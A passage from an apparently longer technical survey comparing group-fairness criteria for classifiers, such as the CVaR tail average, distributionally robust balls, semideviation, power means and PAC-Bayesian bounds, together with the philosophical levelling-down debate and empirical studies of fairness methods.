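The tail average also gives a weaker version of the main guarantee of minimax fairness, that no group does worse than under equal error rates. Suppose one candidate model has error rate e in every group. Its tail average is e, so the model with the lowest tail average has T ≤ e. Under that model, every group or combination of groups with a weight of at least τ has an average error rate of at most e, but a group with a weight below τ can have a higher one. For example, a developer choosing between only A and C by their tail averages at τ = 0.4 would select A. Group 5 would then have an error rate of 20% instead of 19%, while groups 4 and 5 together would average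 17.5%.

### Two equal groups

With two groups of equal weight, the tail average is closely related to the max-gap. Let m be the average error and d the gap, so the groups' error rates are m + d/2 and m − d/2. For τ between 1/2 and 1, the tail contains all of the worse-served group, with weight 1/2, and τ − 1/2 of the other. The tail average is then

[½(m + d/2) + (τ − ½)(m − d/2)] / τ = m + ½(1/τ − 1)d

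This is the average error plus a penalty on the gap between the two groups' error rates. If the rates are 20% and 10% and τ is 0.75, the penalty is one-sixth of the gap, and the tail average is 15 + 10/6 = 16.7%. The penalty grows as τ falls to 1/2, where it is half the gap and the tail average equals the worse-served group's error rate, and both stay the same for smaller τ.

A gap penalty with c above 1/2 rewards making the better-served group worse off. In the objective m + c × d, each extra point of error in that group adds half a point to m and removes c points from the penalty. With c = 0.8, error rates of 20% and 10% score 15 + 8 = 23, while rates of 20% and 15% score 17.5 + 4 = 21.5, which is lower, and therefore better, although neither group has gained. With two equal groups, lowering τ from 1 to 1/2 therefore covers every gap penalty that doesn't encourage levelling down.

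### Seven axioms

Williamson and Menon arrive at CVaR by asking what properties any summary of group error rates should have. They treat the error rate as a random variable whose value depends on which group is drawn, where each group's probability of being drawn equals its weight. For model A, the error rate is 4, 5, 6, 15 or 20% with equal chance. A summary of the groups' error rates then has the same mathematical form as a financial risk measure, which turns an uncertain loss into one number.

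They call a summary a "fairness risk measure" if it satisfies seven axioms:

| Axiom | Requirement | Meaning for fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Convexity | A blend of two lists of error rates scores no higher than the same blend of their scores | Dividing people into finer groups shouldn't by itself make a model look better |
| Positive homogeneity | Multiplying all rates by a positive number multiplies the score by it | The unit of loss doesn't affect which model is best |
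| Monotonicity | If no group's error rises, the score doesn't rise | Lower errors can't count as a deterioration |
| Lower semicontinuity | If every list in a sequence scores at most C, so does the list they approach | None; this is a technical condition |
| Translation invariance | Adding the same amount to every rate adds that amount to the score | An equal change for everyone leaves unfairness as it was |
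| Aversity | The score exceeds the average unless all rates are equal | Inequality carries a penalty |
| Law invariance | The score depends only on how much weight has each error rate | It doesn't matter which group has which rate |

The first five define a coherent risk measure. Williamson and Menon regard positive homogeneity as desirable but not essential, and think that relaxing any of the others would cause problems. They don't claim that measures satisfying all seven are the only legitimate ones.

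The tail average satisfies all the axioms for any τ below 1, and so does the worst-group error. The average error fails only aversity. The max-gap fails monotonicity, translation invariance, and aversity. It fails aversity because B's max-gap of 9 points is below its average error of 13.4%.

The convexity argument is easiest to see in the maximisation formula. If an auditor divides a group in two, the maximum can't fall, because giving both halves the same multiple of their old weight reproduces any reweighting of the original groups. Merging groups, however, can hide errors. In the earlier example of fairness gerrymandering, where the model is wrong only for older women and younger men, the tail average at τ = 0.5 is 20% across the four groups defined by age and sex, but only 10% if the auditor compares women with men.

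Law invariance is more contestable. It requires an error rate of 20% to count the same in a historically disadvantaged group as in a privileged group of the same weight. A regulator who thinks it is worse in the disadvantaged group can account for that only by changing the weights.

Monotonicity is a weak requirement. If group 1's error rate under model A rose from 4% to 14%, the tail average at τ = 0.4 would still be 17.5%. Models can therefore tie on the tail average, so a developer needs a tie-breaker, as under the minimax rule.

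### Two errors in the paper

The average error plus a multiple of the standard deviation is a convex measure, because the standard deviation is proportional to the length of a vector (the groups' weighted distances from the average), and such lengths obey the triangle inequality. Williamson and Menon incorrectly state that this measure is not convex, in both the preprint and the published version of their paper.

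The average plus the standard deviation violates the monotonicity axiom because the score can improve when a group's error rate rises. The paper includes a theorem from Rockafellar and Uryasev's later work that an average plus a deviation is monotone only if the deviation never exceeds the highest rate minus the average. Suppose four of five equal groups have an error rate of 10% and the fifth has a rate of 0%. The average is 8% and the standard deviation is 4 points, which exceeds the 2-point gap between the highest rate and the average. The score is therefore 12%. If the fifth group's error rate rises to 10%, the standard deviation falls to zero and the score improves to 10%.

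Williamson and Menon's conclusion that the measure isn't a fairness risk measure still holds, and so does a practical worry about convexity. Even if every group's loss is convex in the model's parameters, a convex summary of those losses is only certain to be convex in the parameters if it is also monotone.

The second error could mislead someone writing code. For n equal groups, the paper describes CVaR as the mean of the nα highest group losses, but the number should be n(1 − α). With five groups and α = 0.6, using the paper's count means averaging the three highest losses, which gives 13.7% for model A instead of the 17.5% from the correct two. The count also contradicts the paper's statement that CVaR approaches the highest loss as α approaches 1, because nα then approaches n and the mean would cover all the groups. The published version repeats the mistake, but the training objective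 is correct in both versions.

### Training on the tail average

To train on CVaR, a developer minimises the formula with ρ over the model's parameters and ρ together. With n equally weighted groups, the objective is

ρ + (1/(nτ)) Σ max(average loss in group g − ρ, 0)

For a given ρ, groups with losses below the threshold have no influence, and training reduces the excess loss of the others. If the loss is convex in the parameters, so is the whole objective, and the developer can use an ordinary convex solver instead of the repeated game between a regulator and a learner. Royset shows that, with a finite number of outcomes, adding one variable per outcome turns the maximum into simple inequalities. If the losses and constraints are linear, the problem becomes a linear programme.

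Williamson and Menon tested the objective on an artificial two-dimensional dataset and on Adult, with gender as the protected attribute. Each dataset had two groups. They trained linear classifiers with a squared hinge loss, which penalises predictions that are wrong or not confident enough, for values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. They used 100 random splits, each with 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. The baselines were a support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) and an earlier fairness method by Donini and colleagues.

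As α rose, the difference between the two groups' losses shrank and their average loss grew. They compared methods on only one split, where CVaR achieved what they describe as "relatively favourable tradeoffs" for suitable values of α. They acknowledge that the published results measure the squared hinge loss, which was also used in training, although many users would care about the share of wrong predictions. They also acknowledge that the results don't isolate people whose true label is "yes", for whom the method of Donini and colleagues aims to equalise outcomes. In the preprint, they had measured that outcome instead and found the CVaR method competitive.

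The experiment is also limited because its training objective weights the two groups equally. By the identity for two equal groups, the objective reduces to the worse-served group's loss for every α from 0.5 to 0.9. The nine settings therefore contain only five different objectives, and the first four are an average plus a modest gap penalty. The experiment shows that a convex solver can train models with such penalties. It can't show whether using a tail of several groups has advantages over using the single worst group, because that comparison needs at least three groups.

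### The CVaR of gaps

Monteiro Paes and colleagues write that they adopt their definition from Williamson and Menon, but the two measures differ. Williamson and Menon apply CVaR to the error rates, while Monteiro Paes and colleagues apply it to each group's absolute distance from the average error. They use this measure because an auditor needs less data to test for this kind of disparity than for a max-gap.

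At τ = 0.4, model A's CVaR of gaps is 8 points, the mean of a 10-point distance for group 5 and a 6-point distance for group 1. Group 1 has the lowest error rate, so the measure counts the best-off group as a violation. Williamson and Menon also measure deviation, as the tail average minus the average error, but their measure counts only error above the average. For model A it is 17.5 − 10 = 7.5 points, which comes from groups 4 and 5.

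The CVaR of gaps is non-monotone because it counts distances in both directions. If group 1's error rate under A rises from 4% to 6%, the measure improves from 8 to 7.5 points. If the rate falls to 2%, the measure worsens to 9. The tail average of the error rates is 17.5% in all three cases.

A low CVaR of gaps still provides some guarantee, because the tail average of the error rates is at most the average error plus the CVaR of gaps. This holds because a group's absolute distance from the average is never smaller than its excess over the average. For model A, the limit is 18%, close to the true 17.5%. The limit is reassuring only if the average error is also low.

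The two definitions also differ in how they handle a group that only partly fits within the tail. Monteiro Paes and colleagues include only whole groups that fit, but still divide by τ. At τ = 0.3, only group 5 fits, and model A's score is 0.2 × 10/0.3 = 6.7 points, lower than at τ = 0.4 even though the tail is narrower. Including part of the next group to fill the tail would give 8.7. They state that their definition matches standard CVaR when the selected groups exactly fill the tail, so an auditor who uses it should choose a τ that meets this condition.

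### Later methods

Training on CVaR isn't possible for an organisation that buys a finished model and can't retrain it. Soen, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Wrapping for Black-box Predictions*, offer a way to lower the tail average by correcting the model's outputs. Their method takes a predicted probability p and replaces it with

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

An exponent a above 1 makes the prediction more confident, and one between 0 and 1 makes it less confident. With a = 0.5, for example, a prediction of 90% becomes 75%. A negative exponent reverses the prediction. A decision tree sets the exponent for each case. The tree first splits people by group, so correcting one group's predictions doesn't affect the others. The algorithm grows the branch of the worst-served group, and can repeat this for every group in the tail.

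In a made-up hiring example where every applicant has a 70% chance of success, the correction lowers the worst-served group's log-loss from 1.09 to 0.62. Even a perfect forecast of 70% would have a log-loss of 0.61, so little room for improvement remains. Under the method's convergence theorem, the tail average can be made arbitrarily low if every new split of the tree is sufficiently informative. When outcomes are partly random, as they are here, the loss has a floor above zero, so that condition must fail at some point.

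Soen and colleagues also tested the method on American census data, predicting the incomes of Californians in two age groups, divided at 25. They corrected a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and used Williamson and Menon's training method as a baseline. The corrected forest had a lower CVaR than both the original forest and the baseline. With three age groups, the baseline was sometimes better. In the two-group test, the same group remained the worst served through all 32 rounds of correction, so this experiment is again better evidence about the worst-group error than about wider tails. The method performed poorly on a small dataset of German credit records. To make a prediction, it also needs to know each person's group or guess it from their other characteristics.

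A more recent paper addresses ties. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) includes a weighted mixture of the average and the tail average among its ways to combine group losses. With any positive weight on the average, every group affects the score, including those outside the tail, so a Pareto improvement always lowers it. For a mixture of 10% average and 90% tail average at τ = 0.4, model A scores 16.75. If group 1's error rate rose from 4% to 14%, the score would rise to 16.95, but the tail average alone would not change.

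## Which other distributionally robust criteria have been proposed?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model for the worst case over a set of possible data distributions, known as the ambiguity set. When the data fall into groups, the set can consist of different weightings of those groups. A model's score is then

maximum over q in Q of Σ q_g e_g

Here Q is the ambiguity set, and each q in Q is a list of nonnegative group weights that sum to one. The model is trained to minimize the score.

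The score is the average error if Q contains only the original weights w. If Q contains every possible weighting, the maximum puts all the weight on the worst-served group, so the score is the worst-group error. Capping each q_g at w_g/τ gives the tail average, which lies between these two scores. Royset places the average in the tradition of stochastic programming and the worst case in that of robust optimisation.

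If the mix of groups changes to any weighting in Q and the error rates within groups stay the same, the average error can't exceed the score. A larger Q covers more changes but gives a higher, more pessimistic score.

### Balls around the original weights

Another way to build Q is to include every weighting within a fixed distance of w. Two common measures of distance are

- chi-square: Σ w_g (q_g/w_g − 1)²
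- Kullback–Leibler (KL): Σ q_g ln(q_g/w_g)

Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, study a family of criteria that includes both.

Chi-square and KL balls give smoother criteria than a cap on group weights. Under the tail average, a group just above the threshold gets its full extra weight and a group just below it gets none. In a chi-square ball, a group's weight rises linearly with its error rate above a cutoff. In a KL ball, the weight rises exponentially with the error rate.

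For a small chi-square radius r, the score is the average error plus √r times the standard deviation. With r = 0.25, model A scores 10 + 0.5 × 6.4 = 13.2. Unlike the average plus the standard deviation, the chi-square score can't fall when a group's error rises, because no weight in Q is negative. In the earlier case of four groups with 10% error and a fifth with none, the chi-square score at r = 1 is 10%, and it stays at 10% when the fifth group's error rises to 10%.

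To compare the sets fairly, one can match their sizes. Any weighting that respects the cap w_g/τ has a chi-square distance of at most 1/τ − 1 and a KL distance of at most ln(1/τ). Balls with these radii contain the whole capped set, so their scores are at least as high as the tail average. For τ = 0.4 the radii are 1.5 and 0.92, and the scores are (in per cent, lowest in bold):

| Allowed weightings | A | B | C | D |
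|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped weights (CVaR) | 17.5 | 18 | 19 | **16.5** |
| Chi-square ball | 17.8 | 18 | 19 | **16.9** |
| KL ball | 18.4 | 18 | 19 | **17.7** |

D is best in every row, but the KL ball ranks B ahead of A. The KL ball allows up to 77% of the weight on A's worst group, compared with 59% for the chi-square ball and 50% for the cap.

A given radius protects large groups more fully than small ones. Putting all the weight on a group with a 20% share requires a radius of 4 for a chi-square ball and 1.6 for a KL ball. For a group with a 2% share, the required radii are 49 and 3.9.

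### The average plus the excess above it

Dentcheva and Tian (2025), in *Robust and Fair Multi-Class Classification via Systemic Risk*, use a criterion called the mean plus upper semideviation. In its simplest form, with m as the average error, it is

m + κ Σ w_g max(e_g − m, 0), with κ between 0 and 1

Only groups with above-average error add to the second term. Under model A, groups 4 and 5 exceed the average by 5 and 10 points, which averages to 3 points over all five groups. With κ = 1, A scores 13.0, D 13.6, B 15.2 and C 19.0.

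The follow-up paper, *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures* (Dentcheva and Tian, 2026), also gives a simplified formula that compares every pair of groups. The two formulas agree when there are two groups, but not always when there are more. For A, the simplified formula gives 13.4 instead of 13.0.

This criterion also has an ambiguity set, and κ sets its size. If groups with above-average error hold a share s of the weight, the worst-case weighting multiplies their weights by 1 + κ(1 − s) and the other groups' weights by 1 − κs. Both factors are positive, so every group keeps some weight and a Pareto improvement always lowers the score. The tail average and the worst-group error lack this property.

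The drawback is that no group's weight can reach twice its original value. In the earlier example with 2,520 equal groups, where one has 50% error and the rest have 5%, the score is 5.04%, barely above the average of 5.02%. Dentcheva and Tian's general formula can give large excesses more influence by squaring the excesses before averaging them and then taking the square root, which raises the score to 5.9%.

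### Systemic risk measures

In finance, a systemic risk measure combines the risks of a system's parts into one figure. Dentcheva and Tian apply the idea to classifiers by nesting three risk measures. The first summarises individual losses among people with the same group and true label, the second combines the groups within each label, and the third combines the labels. They prove that the result is still convex and monotone if each layer is a coherent risk measure. Each layer can have its own κ.

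Dentcheva and Tian's 2025 experiment used the same drug survey as Abernethy and colleagues to predict whether someone had used a drug in the past year, with gender as the protected attribute. They gave 20% of the training examples the wrong gender to imitate unreliable records. They compared the two groups' true positive rates, the share of actual "yes" cases predicted as "yes", and measured fairness by dividing the lower rate by the higher. Over 20 runs, this ratio averaged 0.896 for their method, 0.788 for an ordinary support vector machine and 0.869 for a robust classifier with fairness constraints. In the same order, the F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that balances false positives against false negatives, were 0.810, 0.815 and 0.793. Dentcheva and Tian acknowledge that the intervals for the fairness ratio overlap heavily.

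The 2026 experiments are larger, with 100 runs each. On the Adult income data, with three racial groups, the ratio was 0.876 for Dentcheva and Tian's method and 0.743 for the support vector machine, and their method's F1 score was slightly higher too. With 20% of the race labels wrong in training, their method's ratio was still 0.874. Dentcheva and Tian also trained models to predict public health insurance coverage in California and tested them in eight states, including California. Across ten combinations of sex and race, their method's average ratio was 0.665, compared with 0.565 for the support vector machine. Average F1 was almost the same for both, but in Texas their method's F1 was 0.640, compared with 0.675 for the support vector machine.

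Varying κ one layer at a time helps to explain these gains. On Adult, raising κ from 0 to 1 in the layer that combines groups increased the ratio for race from 0.764 to 0.839. On the insurance data, the same change had almost no effect, and the improvement came from the layer that combines the two labels, which doesn't compare groups. One possible reason is that predicting the positive label more often raises every group's true positive rate, which increases the ratio even if the gap between groups stays the same. For example, rates of 50% and 60% have a ratio of 0.83, while rates of 70% and 80% have a ratio of 0.88.

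The experiments therefore support a narrower conclusion than the theory might suggest. They measure differences between the groups' true positive rates but don't report the highest group error, which a reader concerned about the worst-served group would need to know.

### Power means and exponential tilting

A power mean raises each error rate to a power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root:

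(Σ w_g e_gᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the average error, and as p grows it approaches the worst-group error. With p = 2, A scores √140.4 ≈ 11.8 and D scores 12.4.

The case for power means comes from welfare economics. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, adapts the standard axioms for measuring a society's wellbeing to measure its overall harm, or "malfare". Applied to error rates, the requirements are:

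- The score changes continuously, and rises if one group's error rises while the others stay the same.
- Swapping the error rates of two groups with equal weight makes no difference.
- If two models differ only on some groups, the other groups' error rates don't affect which model is better. This property is called separability.
- Multiplying every rate by a positive number multiplies the score by it, and the score is 1 if every rate is 1.
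- Shifting error from a worse-served group to a better-served one of equal weight, without reversing their order, never raises the score.

With three or more groups, the first four requirements leave only power means, and the last restricts p to 1 or more.

Power means differ from CVaR mainly in being separable, which means that groups with the same error rate under two models don't affect how the models rank. Suppose two of five equal groups have error rates of 10% and 10% under one model, and 0% and 18% under another, while each of the other three groups has the same rate under both. If those three rates are zero, CVaR, taken here as the mean of the two worst rates, is 10% for the first model and 9% for the second, so it favors the second. If one of the three is instead 20%, CVaR is 15% and 19%, so it favors the first. A power mean would rank the models the same way in both cases. Whether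 a criterion should be separable is debatable, since someone who cares most about the worst-served groups may have good reason to consider which other groups are badly served.

Power means violate translation invariance, one of Williamson and Menon's axioms. Adding 10 points to every error rate under A raises its score for p = 2 by less than 10 points, from 11.8 to 21.0. Power means with p above 1 therefore don't fit the general form with Q, where the weights sum to one and adding 10 points to every rate always adds exactly 10 to the score.

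Exponential tilting makes the opposite choice. Li and colleagues studied it as a training objective under the name "tilted empirical risk minimisation". Applied to groups, the formula is

(1/t) ln Σ w_g exp(t × e_g)

Tilting satisfies separability and translation invariance, but doubling every rate doesn't double the score. The value of t therefore depends on the unit, and 0.2 for rates in per cent is equivalent to 20 for rates written as fractions. At that setting, D scores 13.7, A 14.0, B 14.9 and C 19. Tilting is closely related to the KL ball, but it allows every weighting, however far from w, and reduces the weighted error by 1/t times the weighting's KL distance from w. Only the ordinary average is separable, translation invariant and proportional to the rates.

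### What the PAC-Bayesian bounds guarantee

For all these criteria, if every group's measured error rate is within ε of its true value, the score is within ε of its true value as well. Cousins contrasts this stability with some measures of welfare, such as the geometric mean, which can be very hard to estimate. The remaining question is how large ε might be, especially when the model was fitted to the data used to measure its error rates.

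PAC-Bayesian theory addresses this question. It compares the trained model with a distribution over models fixed before training, called the prior, and gives a weaker guarantee the further training has moved from that prior. Atbir and colleagues prove such bounds for criteria that combine a divergence ball with a cap on the weights. (They write α for the tail share, here τ.) For n groups with m_g examples each, and losses between 0 and 1, their main bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

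true score ≤ measured score + √( Σ w_g [K + ln(2n√m_g / δ)] / (2τm_g) )

K measures how much more likely this particular model is after training than it was under the prior. The radius of the ball doesn't appear in the margin of error, so a smaller ball lowers only the score. Setting τ to the smallest group's weight makes the cap irrelevant, so the bound also covers the worst-group error.

The margin can be large even when K is zero, as for a model fixed in advance. With five equal groups of 1,000 people, τ = 0.4 and 95% confidence, the margin is 10.5 percentage points. Model A's measured tail average is 17.5%, so the bound would guarantee only that its true tail average is at most 28%. With 10,000 people per group, the margin falls to 3.5 points.

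Small groups widen the margin if they have the same weight as large ones. If one of the five groups had 50 people instead of 1,000, the margin would be 21 points with equal weights, but only 11 points with weights proportional to group size, because the small group would then hardly affect the score.

Atbir and colleagues tested the bounds on 19 datasets and focused on the four with the most imbalanced classes. The groups were the classes the model had to predict, not demographic groups. They trained a network on half of the training data, then used the other half to adjust it and calculate the bound. The adjustment used a learning rate of 10⁻⁸ for ten passes through the data, so it can hardly have changed the network. The result is therefore close to an ordinary test on held-out data with a margin of error added.

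The bounds were loose for small τ and became tighter as τ rose. The group bound was below the maximum loss of 1, and therefore informative, when τ was relatively high. Training with the group bound also gave the best F-scores on the four most imbalanced datasets. But the value of τ that gave the tightest bound differed from the one that gave the best F-score in 68 of 76 comparisons.

A second bound treats each person as a separate group. It was generally tighter than an earlier CVaR bound by Mhammedi and colleagues, but it limits a different quantity, the distance between the measured CVaR and its average over repeated samples. That average can be lower than the true CVaR but never higher, so the second bound doesn't by itself give an upper limit on the true CVaR.

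They also report similar results for a KL-based criterion and take this as confirmation that the bounds work beyond CVaR. However, their KL-based criterion is identical to CVaR. It caps each group's weight at w_g/τ and limits the KL distance to ln(1/τ), but any weighting that meets the cap also meets the KL limit. The theorem still covers other criteria, but this experiment doesn't test them.

### Choosing between the criteria

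A cap is the easiest setting to justify to someone outside the field. An organisation that expects no group's share of its users to grow by more than a factor of 2.5 can set τ = 0.4 and use the tail average. A chi-square or KL radius does not translate directly into a limit like this, so these criteria make more sense when a developer wants weights that change gradually.

The average plus semideviation is a simple way to make every group count, but it is poor at finding a small group with very high error. A power mean suits someone who compares error rates proportionally, so that when all groups are affected, a rise from 1% to 2% matters in the same way as a rise from 10% to 20%. Tilting is better for someone who compares error rates in percentage points.

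A criterion's parameter value can matter more than its formula. In the four-model example, the power mean ranks A first for p up to about 2.8, D up to about 12.5, and B beyond that. Tilting gives the same sequence, with changes at t of about 0.15 and 0.67. The average plus semideviation ranks A first even at κ = 1.

A developer can't use the data to choose the strength either, because choosing the value with the tightest bound would always give τ = 1, the ordinary average. The developer can instead calculate which model is best at each setting in a range, then ask whoever is responsible for the decision whether moving from A to D is worth 1.6 more points of average error.

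## Is it fairer to equalise error rates or to reduce the highest ones?

Model C has the same error rate in every group, but model D has a lower error rate than C in four groups and a higher one in none. Anyone who judges fairness only by whether error rates are equal must still prefer C. Few people would choose C for a hospital or a bank. But equal error rates remain a common test of fairness in machine learning, and there are better arguments for them than this example suggests.

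### Five criteria, four properties

| Criterion | Does a low score bound every group's error? | Is it monotone? | Does a low score limit inequality? | Can other groups' gains offset one group's loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | Loosely | Yes | Loosely | Yes, for any group |
| Worst-group error | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only to the score itself | Only if the highest rate doesn't rise |
| Tail average | Yes for groups at least as large as the tail, loosely for others | Yes | As far as it bounds the groups' rates | Yes, even if the highest rate rises |
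| Max-gap | No | No | Yes | Yes, and it can favour losses that help nobody |
| CVaR of gaps | No | No | Yes, but less tightly for small groups | Yes, and it can favour losses that help nobody |

No group's error rate can exceed the worst-group error. The average gives a much looser limit, and the tail average falls between the two. The gap measures don't limit error, since C would still score zero on both if its error rate were 90% in every group.

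Three of the five measures are monotone, meaning that they never improve when some groups get worse and none gets better. The two gap measures are not monotone, since both improve in a move from D to C.

A low worst-group error rate limits inequality because error rates can't be negative, so the gap between any two groups can't exceed the highest rate. Model B's highest rate is 18%, so its groups could still differ by as much as 18 points, but if every group's error rate is below 1%, the gap must be below one point. The CVaR of gaps is an average over several groups, so a single group's gap from the average error rate can be larger than the CVaR, as group 5's is under model A.

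The last column shows how the worst-group criterion differs from the tail average. Moving from B to D lowers both the average error and the tail average at τ = 0.4, but the worst-group criterion rules out the move because group 5's error rises. However, that criterion doesn't protect groups whose error is below the highest, as the move from A to B showed.

### The levelling-down objection

The philosophical argument against choosing C comes from Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995). Parfit calls people "telic egalitarians" if they believe that it is "in itself bad if some people are worse off than others". If the better off suffer a misfortune that brings them down to everyone else's level, inequality disappears, so telic egalitarians must regard the misfortune as good in one way. Yet it is "worse for some people, and better for no one" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's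 *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value*, 2025). Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection.

How much the objection matters depends on what else an egalitarian values. Someone who cares only about equality prefers C to D and is indifferent between C and a model with 1% error in every group. Most egalitarians are pluralists, who also want people to be better off. A strong pluralist sometimes prefers the more equal outcome even when nobody gains from it. A moderate pluralist never does, but still thinks C is better than D in one respect.

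A designer can become a strong pluralist without meaning to. If the training objective is the average error plus λ times the standard deviation, C scores better than D once λ exceeds about 1.7.

Some philosophers reply that moderate pluralism avoids the objection because it always counts levelling down as worse overall. Parfit (2012) rejects this reply, arguing that a moral theory should also be right about which facts make an outcome better or worse. This dispute matters little in practice for someone choosing a model, since a moderate pluralist picks D over C anyway.

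Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) apply the objection to machine learning in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They think the field has adopted strict egalitarianism by default, because it defines fairness as a small gap between groups and lets the optimiser close that gap by any means. In one of their examples, a hospital that screens for cancer could equalise the rate of missed cancers by missing more of them in the better-served group. They propose "minimum rate constraints" instead, which require every group's performance to reach an acceptable level. This is close to capping every group's error rate at γ, as in the second problem that Diana and colleagues study.

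### Evidence from computer vision

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, tested whether fairness methods level down in practice. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for attributes such as glasses, grey hair and smiling. The two groups were people labelled "male" and everyone else. The researchers trained networks to recognise 13 attributes using each of seven existing fairness methods, and compared them with similar networks trained without the method.

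The table shows the average change over the 13 attributes, in percentage points. The last column gives the gap in true positive rates, a standard measure of success for such methods. The last row is the paper's own method.

| Method | Accuracy, better-served group | Accuracy, worse-served group | Lowest true positive rate | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | −0.31 | −0.46 | +2.65 | 15.2 → 7.7 |
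| Domain-discriminative training | +0.03 | −0.13 | −2.03 | 15.2 → 15.1 |
| Domain-independent training | −0.62 | −0.59 | +8.96 | 15.2 → 9.6 |
| Adversarial training | −0.51 | −1.44 | −16.37 | 15.2 → 18.9 |
| Debiasing with synthetic images | −0.43 | −0.29 | −0.09 | 12.5 → 9.1 |
| Penalty on the gap | −0.04 | −2.28 | −9.00 | 12.5 → 3.8 |
| FairMixup | −3.43 | −5.08 | −28.65 | 8.0 → 3.6 |
| g-SMOTE (Zietlow and colleagues) | +0.13 | +0.21 | −3.02 | 12.5 → 15.1 |

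All seven existing methods lowered accuracy for the worse-served group, and six lowered it for the better-served group too. The penalty on the gap reduced the gap by more than two-thirds, which would look like a success from the last column alone, but it did so by finding fewer true cases in both groups.

In five of the seven rows, the worse-served group lost more accuracy and the accuracy gap widened, although Zietlow and colleagues write in their abstract that the best-performing groups lost the most. Those five results are worse than levelling down in Parfit's sense, which leaves the worst off where they were.

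Reweighting raised the lowest true positive rate by about 3 points and domain-independent training raised it by about 9, while each lowered the worse-served group's accuracy by only about half a point. If a missed case does much more harm than a false alarm, as it may in cancer screening, people in that group are better off, and the accuracy figures understate the value of both methods. But a network can also raise its true positive rate just by predicting positive more often, which is why Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging models by worst-group accuracy.

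They attribute the losses to the capacity of modern networks. A large network can fit its training photographs almost perfectly, so both groups have close to zero training error and a parity constraint on the training data has nothing left to correct. The gap appears only on new photographs, where the network generalises less well for one group than for the other. A method that ignores this difference can still shrink the gap by making the network worse overall, for instance by adding noise to training. The explanation doesn't apply to small models such as logistic regression, which don't fit their training data this closely.

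Their own method, g-SMOTE, creates new training photographs by blending similar existing ones. It raised accuracy in both groups, yet the gap in true positive rates widened from 12.5 to 15.1 points, so an auditor who looked only at that gap would have preferred the original network. (The lowest true positive rate did fall by 3 points, so the method helped both groups only if all errors count equally.)

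In another experiment, they divided each gender group by whether the person had the attribute, which separates false positives from false negatives. They then generated extra photographs for whichever of the four groups had the lowest accuracy on held-out data. Reducing the highest error rates in this way also brought the groups closer together. Worst-group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1% and the gap in true positive rates fell from 22.0 to 12.3 points, while overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

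The evidence comes from one dataset and a few kinds of network, and some of the differences are only a few tenths of a point. It is still a good reason not to accept a smaller gap as proof that anyone benefited.

### Equality as a claim, and as a matter of standing

Temkin's *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* defends egalitarianism against the objection by denying its main assumption, that an outcome can't be worse in any respect unless it is worse for someone. If he is right, C has something in its favour, although only a strong form of egalitarianism would justify choosing it over D.

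Another reply draws on Parfit's own account of deontic egalitarians, who don't think inequality makes an outcome worse. They object to the way someone brought it about, for example by denying some people their fair share. On this view, a bank wrongs members of group 5 if its model is inaccurate about them through carelessness, but their complaint doesn't imply that C is better than D in any respect.

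But Parfit also points out that for a deontic egalitarian, an inequality that nobody could have avoided isn't unjust. If the bank has done everything it can for group 5, the group may have no remaining grounds for complaint. The deontic view therefore gives a better reason to investigate why a gap exists than to close it by any means available.

The philosopher Sune Holm has tried to justify parity using John Broome's theory of fairness. Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, object that Broome's principle would require individuals to have equal chances of an accurate prediction, and that equal group rates don't ensure this. Suppose everyone in one group has a 10% chance of a wrong decision, while in another group half the members have a 20% chance and the rest have none. Both groups have a 10% error rate, even though individuals' chances differ. This also counts against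 the worst-group error and the tail average as measures of how fairly a model treats individuals, since both are calculated from the same group rates.

Inequality can also be bad because of its effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2002) describes a form of egalitarianism which holds that people should relate to one another as equals or have equal social status. A large gap in error rates might damage that equality. In the British police test, for example, Black women had the highest rate of false matches at the looser threshold, and white men had none. Black women could reasonably conclude that the police care less about mistakes that affect them.

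More false matches for white men would make the rates more equal, but the same number of Black women would still be wrongly listed as candidates. Whether levelling down in this way would improve anyone's standing is an empirical question, and Mittelstadt and colleagues find that researchers in the field don't do the measurement and analysis needed to justify it on those grounds. They also point out that levelling down can itself cause stigma and weaken solidarity.

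### When places are scarce

Levelling down is easier to defend when groups compete for the same thing, a case that Mittelstadt and colleagues also discuss. Suppose an employer's screening tool is good at recognising strong candidates from one group and poor at recognising them from another. If the tool became equally poor for both, no group's error rate would fall, but the second group would probably get more of the jobs, a gain that error rates don't measure.

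*Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) analyses decisions in which an organisation has a fixed number of places, such as specialist appointments, and wants to give them to people who need them. A group's benefit is the share of its members who both need a place and get one. Max-min fairness makes the lowest group benefit as high as possible.

Max-min fairness coincides with equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates, when the groups have the same proportion of people in need, the allocation uses every place, each group could benefit from more places, and there is a wide enough choice of allocation rules. There is then no need to choose between equalising rates and helping the worst-served group, but doing either can greatly reduce the overall benefit.

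Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, 100 of whom need an appointment, and the clinic has 100 appointments. In group 1, good medical records identify 100 people who each have a 90% chance of needing one. In group 2, the records are useless, so everyone has a 10% chance.

| Rule | Appointments for group 1 | Appointments for group 2 | People in need who get one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help as many people as possible | 100 | 0 | 90 |
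| Max-min fairness, or equal opportunity | 10 | 90 | 9 + 9 = 18 |
| Proportional fairness | 50 | 50 | 45 + 5 = 50 |

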